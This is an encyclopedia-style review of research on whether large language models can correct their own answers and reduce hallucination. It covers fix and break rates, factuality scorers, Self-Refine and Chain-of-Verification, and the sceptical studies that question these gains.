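# Self-correction in large language models and whether it reduces hallucination

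## What self-correction and hallucination mean, and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes replies to requests. Its replies are usually fluent but sometimes contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. Self-correction is any procedure that uses feedback on a model's output to revise that output or the model itself, with the model doing at least part of the work.

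Many researchers have proposed self-correction as a remedy for hallucination, but they disagree about when it works, partly because much of the best-known work tests whether models can correct their answers to arithmetic and logic problems. Wrong answers to those problems come from mistakes in the steps. A false date of birth is a different kind of error, and a method that catches arithmetic mistakes may not help with it.

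### Why fluent text can be false

Most current models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as predicting each token from the tokens before it. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this loop checks facts unless a developer has connected the model to a search engine or another tool.

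Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

They also prove that errors like this would appear even if the training text contained no mistakes. The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which it missorts statements. Two correction terms lower this bound, but both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and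 the model's probabilities fit its training text. A good model sorts spellings well because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can easily avoid such errors by replying "I don't know" to everything. Declining to answer is called abstention.

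### Three kinds of wrong output

A reasoning error is a wrong step or answer in a problem that a reader can solve from the information given. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give an example from a model they had trained in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model had to find the remainder when (*n*+2)(*n*+4)(*n*+6) is divided by 7, given that *n* itself leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3.

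A hallucination can be a false statement about the world or a statement that contradicts a supplied source. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives an example of each. In the first, a model is asked for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal and names Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. In the second, a user asks for a summary of a passage about playing basketball with "my friend Hill", and the model calls the friend Lucas.

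These three mistakes need different corrections. Anyone can divide 192 by 7 again or check the summary against the passage. But the question about Afonso doesn't contain his mother's name, which has to come from the model's training or from outside the model.

Some errors are both hallucinations and reasoning errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got 2 or 3 in ten trials. They class this as an "intrinsic" hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. It is also a reasoning error, because the prompt contains everything needed to count the one D, so evidence about such cases belongs with the evidence about arithmetic.

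Researchers use the term even more loosely in practice. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest group confident falsehoods with answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe…". Kim and colleagues would exclude hedged answers because a hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. They also divide hallucinations by whether any rewording of the question, or change of instruction or sampling setting, produces the right answer. If one does, the model could reach the information without outside help, so it may be able to correct its own mistake. If every version fails, the model probably needs new information or more training.

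### Who finds the error, and when

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) divides correction into three roles. A language model writes an output in response to an input. A critic gives feedback based on the input and output. A refiner uses the input, output and feedback to repair the output or change the model that wrote it. One model can fill all three roles, or the critic can be a search engine, a program that runs code or a second model.

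Feedback can be a number or written text. A score of 0 for the answer about Afonso's mother is easy to use in training or in a search among candidate answers, but it doesn't show what was wrong. A written comment can identify the name as the error and suggest a better one.

Pan and colleagues then sort methods by when the repair takes place:

- Training-time correction uses feedback on outputs to change the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. In self-training, for instance, a critic filters the model's own outputs and developers train the model on those that pass.
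- Generation-time correction uses feedback to steer or repair a text while the model is producing it. A critic may score each step of a proof, so that the search abandons a bad line early.
- Post-hoc correction revises a finished output and leaves the weights alone. It often runs for several rounds, and it works on commercial models whose weights the user cannot touch.

The source of the feedback matters at least as much as the timing. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question, its own answer and its own knowledge. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as search results, the output of a program or another model's critique. Oracle feedback uses the correct answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls experiments that rely on oracle feedback unrealistic, because someone who already has the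 correct answer doesn't need the model's correction. Oracle feedback is legitimate during training, though. Kumar and colleagues checked their model's answers against the correct ones during training but did not give it that feedback during testing.

Kamoi and colleagues, who doubt that prompting alone is enough for self-correction in most tasks, also define the term more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do. They use it only for refining a response at inference, when the model is in use. This would exclude training a model to give better first answers, but not training it to revise well. They also exclude self-consistency, which means sampling several answers to one question and taking the most common, because it doesn't refine any answer. Pan and colleagues count the related practice of ranking several candidates as generation-time correction. Two surveys can therefore reach different conclusions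 about self-correction partly because they define it differently.

### Fix rate and break rate

Revision can correct wrong answers but can also make right answers wrong, and final accuracy alone doesn't show how often each happens. Let *a* be the share of questions the model answers correctly at first. The fix rate *f* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the break rate *b* is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong.

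Of all questions, a share *a* starts right, and a fraction 1 − *b* of those stays right. A share 1 − *a* starts wrong, and a fraction *f* of those becomes right. The new accuracy is therefore *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. Subtracting the old accuracy *a* leaves

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*.

Revision raises accuracy only when the fix rate *f* exceeds *b* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *b* is the break rate and *a* is the model's accuracy before revision. At a break rate of 2%, a model that is right half the time gains if it fixes more than 2% of its mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so it must fix more than 18%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the multiplier *a*/(1 − *a*) reaches 19 at 95% accuracy, where a break rate above about 5% would lower accuracy even if the model fixed every mistake.

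This is simple arithmetic and holds for any set of questions scored twice by the same right-or-wrong rule. Several researchers have arrived at it using different terms. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call the fix rate a "critique score" and report 1 − *b* as a "confidence level". Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses the terms recovery and harm. The table gives four of the cases they measured, with the fix rate each model would have needed to break even.

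| Model and test | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Fix rate needed | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 4.0% | +25.5 | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 45.6% | −1.1 | Zhang |
| GPT-4 Turbo, multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 84.3% | 49.6% | 11.6% | 62.3% | −2.0 | Yang and colleagues |
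| Gemini 1.5 Flash, harder mathematics (MATH) | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% | −11.2 | Kumar and colleagues |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers, but its accuracy still fell because it started with many more right answers and few wrong ones. It spoiled 159 answers and corrected 122. GPT-4 Turbo corrected half its errors and also ended with lower accuracy. Only its test, which draws heavily on learned knowledge, comes close to measuring false statements about the world. The arithmetic and mathematics rows cover reasoning errors, and the reading questions are about a supplied passage.

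Published figures for fixes and breaks use different denominators. Kumar and colleagues report that the Gemini model fixed 4.6% of all problems and broke 15.8%. Dividing by the 47.4% it first got wrong and the 52.6% it first got right gives the rates in the table, both about twice as large. One sentence in the same paper gives fixes as a share of wrong answers (14.5% after training) but breaks as a share of all problems (1.4%). Zhang also plots shares of all questions when comparing prompts, and labels them as such.

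Other papers report only the accuracy before and after, which shows little beyond the net change. Reitich works through one such case, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own arithmetic. The model may have fixed none of its nine mistakes and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or fixed all nine and changed seventeen right answers to wrong ones.

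The two rates also depend on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues changed Llama3-8B's prompt to urge it to find faults, its average fix rate over three tests rose from 29% to 49%, and its break rate rose from 9% to 32%. A prompt urging confidence lowered both. Much of what looks like better error-finding may be a greater tendency to change answers, whether right or wrong.

The same calculation extends to repeated rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models the case where each round receives only the latest answer, so the chances of a fix and a break on a given question stay constant. The chance of a right answer then approaches *f*/(*f* + *b*). With a fix rate of 18% and a break rate of 2%, that limit is 90%, which is also the break-even point worked out above. Each further round moves the model closer to the limit without crossing it.

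The formula does not distinguish a wrong answer from a declined one. If a model first gives a false birthday and on review replies that it does not know, a right-or-wrong rule scores both answers as wrong, so accuracy stays the same even though the model has removed a hallucination. If the model instead withdraws a true birthday, the rule records a break even though the model has said nothing false. Tests of short factual answers therefore often use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted.

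### Scoring longer texts

A biography of several paragraphs usually contains both true and false statements, so evaluators typically split it into claims, short statements that someone can check one at a time. Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that are true or supported. Factual recall is the share of the relevant true facts that the text contains.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for measuring precision. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into about 26 to 41 "atomic facts", and had human annotators check each fact against English Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and a system's score is the average over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and the search-assisted Perplexity AI 71%. The team also built an automatic version,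 in which a language model does the splitting and checking. Its estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

The method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, that all facts are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but an unsupported fact is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity AI and found that 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Others were missing from the page or were matters of opinion, and three were annotators' mistakes.

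Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the approach to texts that mix facts with advice, opinion and figures of speech. Their extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns with names, and it skips unverifiable content, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. Each remaining claim becomes a Google query, and a language model uses up to ten results to label the claim supported or unsupported. The unsupported label covers both contradicted and inconclusive claims. In a human check of 320 claims, the evidence contradicted only nine and was inconclusive for 135, so the label mostly marks claims that the search failed to settle.

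VeriScore also estimates recall. If a text has *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, precision is *S*/*T*. Recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that type of prompt. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value of either pulls it down. If *K* is 25 and a biography makes 20 claims, 15 of them supported, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1@K is 67%. If a revision then deletes the five unsupported claims, precision rises to 100% and F1@K to 75%, even though the revision replaces none of them with correct facts.

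The median is a poor measure of how much a reader should be told, since it depends on how much the tested models write. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead extracts reference facts from documents retrieved for each question and counts how many the answer covers. This measures recall more directly, but it depends on what is retrieved. On biographies of 183 people from the FActScore test, the paper put GPT-4o-mini's precision at 13%, whereas human annotators had put the older ChatGPT's at 58%. The newer model is unlikely to have been so much worse, and the few documents retrieved probably left many true claims without support. Recall has also been studied less than precision, as *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) observes, and most published scores for long texts measure only precision.

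Another weakness of automatic scorers is that they tend to credit any supported claim, even one that doesn't answer the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training models to be more factual. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. The choices of evidence source, *K* and judging model each affected the scores more than any of the five methods did.

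## The view that a model can check and revise its own answer

The simplest way to correct a model's answer is to ask the same model to check it. This form of post-hoc correction needs no training, search engine or second model, so anyone who uses a chatbot can try it. Supporters argue that a model often has enough knowledge to detect its own mistake, and that a suitable prompt can get it to use that knowledge.

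### Why checking might be easier than answering

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ask why a model that can recognise a mistake would make it in the first place. They answer that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, and compare this to the idea in computer science that checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. One of their test tasks gives the model a logical formula made of short clauses and asks for true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With nine variables, there are 512 possible combinations, but anyone can check a proposed answer clause by clause, and a single failed clause proves it wrong.

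The argument is weaker for facts. Nothing in the name Urraca of Castile shows that she was not the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, so checking that answer takes the same knowledge as answering correctly. But a model may fail to use knowledge it has. It writes a list or a biography without going back to remove wrong entries, and the request prompts it to add more items that fit the pattern. A separate, short question about one item may lead the model to recall a fact it did not use in the longer answer.

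Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this view on summaries. They trained models on critiques written by people rather than only prompting them. Each model summarised one aspect of a supplied passage and then criticised its own summary, so the errors were omissions and departures from the passage, which a careful reader could find by rereading it. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found fewer faults in those summaries. Rewriting also improved the larger models' summaries but did little for the smaller models'. However, writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the model rated best worked about as well, with roughly the same computation.

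The same experiments gave some evidence that the models had information about flaws that they left out of their critiques. The team compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, and the other used the written critiques, with people judging how serious each criticism was. The model's estimate picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink as models grew.

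### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method that needs no training. A single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, using a separate prompt for each step. The critique prompt contains examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a particular change. The rewriting prompt includes every earlier draft and critique, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the model finds nothing left to improve.

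In one example, the model had to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to *N*, and it wrote a loop that adds them one at a time. It then criticized the loop as slow, suggested the formula *N*(*N*+1)/2, and rewrote the code to use it.

Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's preference score for replies in a conversation rose from 25% to 75%, and its score for writing a sentence that contained 20 to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%. More drafts alone do not seem to explain these gains, because human judges preferred ChatGPT's refined outputs to all of four attempts made without refinement. The content of the feedback also mattered when ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review. It scored 43% with specific feedback, 31% with generic feedback and zero with none.

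None of the seven tasks measured factual accuracy. The closest to a test of reasoning errors was school arithmetic, where GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's did not change. For 94% of the arithmetic problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain on arithmetic exceeded five points only when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong (oracle feedback).

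The larger gains came on tasks with many acceptable outputs, where the model can improve an answer by making it livelier or adding a missing word. Some of those gains are open to doubt, since other researchers later found that a clearer first prompt removed the advantage on the required-words task. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in code and arithmetic. In 33% of them the critique misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The rewriting step was at fault in only 6%. A method for correcting factual errors would therefore need a better way to find them.

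### How Chain-of-Verification works

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the general critique with specific factual questions. Their method has four steps, which they illustrate with a request for politicians born in New York City:

1. **Draft.** The model answers as usual. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
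2. **Plan.** The model reads the request and its draft, then writes questions that would test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. **Answer.** The model answers the questions. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. **Rewrite.** The model compares these answers with the draft and writes a new list, which keeps Trump and drops Clinton and Bloomberg.

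The same model does all of this without a search engine. It could give Clinton's birthplace when asked directly, but had not used that fact when asked to list New Yorkers.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four versions of the method, which differ mainly in how they handle the third step:

- The **joint** version plans and answers the questions in a single prompt, so the draft is in view throughout.
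- The **two-step** version plans the questions with the draft in view, then answers them in a new prompt that contains only the questions.
- The **factored** version gives each question its own prompt, which hides both the draft and the answers to the other questions.
- The **factor-and-revise** version adds a comparison to the factored one. For each question, a further prompt shows the model the original claim and the new answer and asks whether they are consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. The rewriting step then uses the results.

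Hiding the draft matters because a draft that lists Clinton among people born in New York makes the model more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. The model may then repeat the error that the check was meant to find.

A question can cause the same problem if it contains the claim being checked. When asked for the date of birth of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. On one set of list questions, the factored version had a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

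The comparison can also go wrong when both statements are true. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the model answers 1836. They present the two dates as an inconsistency for the model to catch. But secession and annexation were separate events and both dates are right, so a model that followed the example would remove a true claim.

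### What the original experiments found

All the main experiments used Llama 65B, an openly available model from Meta, with three worked examples in each prompt. They tested for false statements about the world rather than reasoning errors. The city lists came from 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers scored against the public database Wikidata. The category lists came from 55 harder requests, such as naming orchids found only in Vietnam. Dhuliawala and colleagues scored the biographies with the automatic version of FActScore.

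| Version | Precision, city lists | Precision, category lists | Precision, biographies | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor-and-revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Every version improved on the draft, and the versions that hid the draft did better than the joint version in each test. The gain does not seem to come from extra text alone. When the team told a different model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to think step by step, its precision on the city lists fell from 12% to 8%.

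Much of the gain on lists came from removing names. On the 56 city-list questions, the two-step version cut the average number of false names per question from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of true names from 0.59 to 0.38. It removed roughly ten false names for every true one, but it also removed over a third of the true names, and most of the names that remained were wrong.

The model's accuracy on the checking questions helps explain this pattern. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. If the other 30% or so of its answers are wrong, it will remove some people who belong on the list because it gives the wrong birthplace for them. It will usually still remove people who don't belong, because a wrong birthplace for them will seldom be the city in the request. Checking errors therefore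 remove correct names much more often than they keep incorrect ones.

The results for biographies are better. Multiplying the average score by the average number of facts gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per draft, compared with about 8.8 and 3.5 after factor-and-revise. By this rough estimate, the method halved the unsupported facts and lost only about one supported fact in twenty. The revised biographies also scored higher than those of the search-assisted Perplexity AI, which scored 61.6% on the automatic scorer. The scorer may explain part of this lead, since human annotators in Min and colleagues' study had put Perplexity AI at 71%. Perplexity AI remained better on very rare facts.

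The best sign that the method can replace errors as well as delete them comes from MultiSpanQA, a set of 418 questions with several short answers each. One asks who invented the printing press and in what year. With no documents for the model to consult, the factored version raised F1 from 39% to 48%, precision from 40% to 50%, and recall from 38% to 46%. Deleting answers cannot raise recall, so some revised answers must have contained correct items that the drafts lacked.

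### Whether the gains hold on later models

Later tests are less favourable, especially when the score also rewards completeness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the factor-and-revise version on two Llama 3.1 models in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*. They used four sets of requests for long factual answers and scored the results with VeriScore's F1.

| Requests | 70B model, before | 70B model, after | 8B model, before | 8B model, after |
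|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 51.3 |
| Biographies | 37.1 | 37.7 | 28.9 | 25.1 |

The larger model's score rose slightly on biographies and fell on the other three sets. The smaller model's score fell on all four, by as much as 19 points. Chen and colleagues report that the revised answers had high precision but were often shorter, which lowered their recall. This does not contradict the original results for biographies, because FActScore measures only precision. But the revised answers usually left out too much true information for the higher precision to improve the overall score. The requests were also for as many specific details as possible, which put short answers at a particular disadvantage. GPT-4o judged the larger model's revised answer more helpful than the unrevised one in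 only 31% to 39% of cases.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) tested Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on a wider range of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tasks concern reasoning errors. The closest to a factual test is HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts from Wikipedia. Average accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 80.8% to 83.0% with Chain-of-Verification and to 85.5% with Self-Refine. Simply telling the models to reason step by step before answering gave 83.3%. Each set had only about 100 questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

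The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Chain-of-Verification raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4%. This probably overstates the benefit of checking. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests that the first answers had some other problem, such as their format. In mathematics, the gains were about 6 points on GSM8K and 4 on the harder MATH set.

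Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to revise right and wrong answers collected from several models. On HotpotQA, Chain-of-Verification fixed 52.1% of the wrong answers and broke 6.7% of the right ones, which they regard as good results. Claude's own first answers were right 88.3% of the time. At that accuracy, fixes would add 6.1 percentage points and breaks would subtract 5.9, so the score would barely change. The rates might differ on Claude's own answers.

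These results may not fairly test the method's main idea. Tie and colleagues list one model call per problem for Chain-of-Verification on the MATH problems. With a single call, the draft would stay in the model's context while it answers the checking questions, as in the joint version, which performed worst in the original experiments. Tie and colleagues also found that self-correction had little benefit for models that already had extensive training in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which they put in this group, stayed close to its starting score on most tasks. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

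A stronger model may be a better checker, but its mistakes may be harder to find. In a test on advanced mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) closely follows Chain-of-Verification but trains the model to perform the routine. Each model first answered a trivia question, then answered a related checking question without seeing its first answer. It then answered the original question again with the checking question and its answer in view. If a judging model found that the two answers to the original question disagreed, the correct final response was to abstain. The team then trained the original model to carry out the whole routine itself, leaving its false answers out of the training signal so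 that it would not learn them.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, gave fewer wrong answers on the TriviaQA test, down from 32.2% to 9.8%. Its right answers also fell, from 67.1% to 60.9%, while abstentions rose from 0.8% to about 29%, so it made fewer false statements by withholding answers. It chose fairly well which answers to withhold, since it lost about 6 percentage points of right answers and avoided 22 points of wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B did better still, with wrong answers falling from 22.0% to 9.7% and right answers falling only from 77.0% to 74.3%.

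The independent check therefore still seems useful for finding doubtful claims, but the evidence that it improves answers overall is much weaker. Chen and colleagues found no consistent gain once they counted recall, and the benefit for Qwen and Gemma came from abstention.

### When the draft and the check share a mistake

Whether a model can correct a fact by checking its own answer depends on what it learned in training. If it learned the right fact but did not use it in the draft, as with Clinton's birthplace, a separate question can recover the fact. If it never learned the fact, the check can at best show that the answer is a guess. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement was a good reason to delete the date or abstain, but it did not reveal the right date.

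The method fails when the model has learned something false. Suppose a model strongly but wrongly associates Afonso II with Urraca of Castile as his mother. It names Urraca in the draft and again when asked "Who was the mother of Afonso II?" Hiding the draft makes no difference, because the error comes from the model's weights and not from the text in view. The two answers match, so the false claim stays, and a reader who sees the check may even trust it more. If the draft happens to be right but the check gives the false answer, the model may replace a correct claim with a false one.

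In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) identifies this shared knowledge as the main limitation of Chain-of-Verification. Huang also notes that agreement among repeated answers from one model is not independent confirmation. Dhuliawala and colleagues likewise accept that the model's own abilities limit how much their method can improve its answers, and suggest adding a search engine to the checking step.

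Training a model on its own checks does not remove the problem either. Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only when a correct first answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it. They discarded cases where the model confirmed its own wrong answer, so the training data had no examples of how to respond when the check repeats a mistake.

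## The view that a model cannot correct itself without new information

Saunders and colleagues argued that a model can catch its own mistakes because recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one in the first place.

Their explanation is that a well-trained model with a well-written prompt should already give the best answer it can. Asking the model to review that answer adds no information about the problem, and the longer prompt may steer it towards a worse one. To test this, they re-examined three kinds of method for which gains had been reported. Most of their tests concern reasoning errors.

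### Gains that depended on knowing the answer

Studies of two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains from asking a model to review its work and try again. Huang and colleagues point out that both used oracle feedback, meaning that the experimenters compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right. The model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so its accuracy could not fall.

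With oracle feedback, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Much of that gain could come from guessing. Each question has five options, and a model that has to try again can rule out the option it chose. Picking at random from the remaining four, and if necessary from the remaining three, would fix half its errors in two rounds and raise the score to about 88%.

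Huang and colleagues then removed the oracle feedback, so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
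| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

No score improved after review. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA, so chance could explain the smallest differences. GPT-4's drop in arithmetic is larger, from 191 correct answers to 183 and then 178.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to work out what Terry spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that it had not made and changed the answer to a wrong one.

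The sharp drop on CommonSenseQA probably has a similar cause. The wrong options in that test often seem relevant to the question, so a prompt that hints at a mistake can easily push the model towards one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

### Debate against voting at equal cost

Revision uses several model responses per question, so a fair comparison should give other methods the same number. Huang and colleagues followed this rule when they compared debate with self-consistency. In debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Self-consistency takes a vote among independent answers. They tested both methods with GPT-3.5 on the full school-arithmetic test.

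| Responses per question | Debate among three copies | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not reported | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improved on the 76.7% scored by a single answer, but its second round added nothing, while voting continued to improve. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate is itself a kind of vote, in which the model combines the answers instead of simply counting them.

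The same experiment weakens their opening argument. Voting adds no information from outside the model, yet it raised accuracy by more than 11 points, so the model's first answer was often not the best it could do. With the same amount of compute, copies of this model gained less from reading each other's answers than from making more independent attempts.

### A clearer first prompt

The third test examined Self-Refine's large gain on writing text that contains 20 to 30 given words. It revealed a problem that could affect any test of revision, although this task doesn't measure reasoning errors or false statements.

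The original first prompt did not clearly say that the text must include every word, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revising it with the Self-Refine prompts lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain therefore seems to have come from explaining the task more clearly, which could have been done in the first prompt, using one model call instead of seven.

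### What would count as a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues applied similar criticisms to the wider literature. They argue that papers often ask whether models can correct themselves without saying which of three questions they mean:

- Can a model improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
- Can it improve its best possible first answer with the help of outside information?
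- Is the final answer better than the answer from other methods?

A first answer is the "best possible" if the developers have tried as hard to get it right as the revision, and if the model had access to any information that the revision will use. If a system searches the web only when it revises, an improvement does not show that revision was necessary, because the system could have searched before it first answered. Running a program to find its bugs is different, because the model has to write the program first.

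Answering the third question requires comparing self-correction with strong alternatives, such as self-consistency or a method that generates several answers and ranks them. The first answer does not have to be strong, because only the final result matters.

Several well-known results fail these tests. Kamoi and colleagues found that some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first answer contained examples with the wrong target labels, while its revision prompts had suitable instructions. Studies of harmful text often included the instruction to avoid harm only in the revision prompt.

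They conclude that no major earlier work had shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. They found good evidence that models can correct themselves with reliable outside feedback, and some evidence that they can after training on large sets of corrections. They think models can usually repair an error once they have reliable feedback, but have difficulty producing that feedback. On the third question, they found too few comparisons with strong competitors to reach a conclusion.

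The exceptions are tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers to make 24. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Another exception, the lists of politicians in Chain-of-Verification, is relevant to hallucination because it concerns facts. The model can check each name on a list with a separate question.

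### Whether the prompts caused the losses

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the losses on two features of the sceptics' experiments. One is the wording of the prompts, because instructions such as "find problems" imply that the first answer is wrong. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly says that a snake in tall grass would be in a field, but switches to a tropical forest when told to find problems and improve the answer.

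The other feature is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues show why this could matter when the review ends in a verdict of right or wrong. If the model gives the verdict "right" a probability of *α* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

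*α*^(1/*T*) / (*α*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *α*)^(1/*T*)).

When *α* is 0.7, the model gives the less likely verdict 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% at 0.5, and almost never as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature therefore prevents the verdict from changing at random, but it doesn't help when the more likely verdict is wrong.

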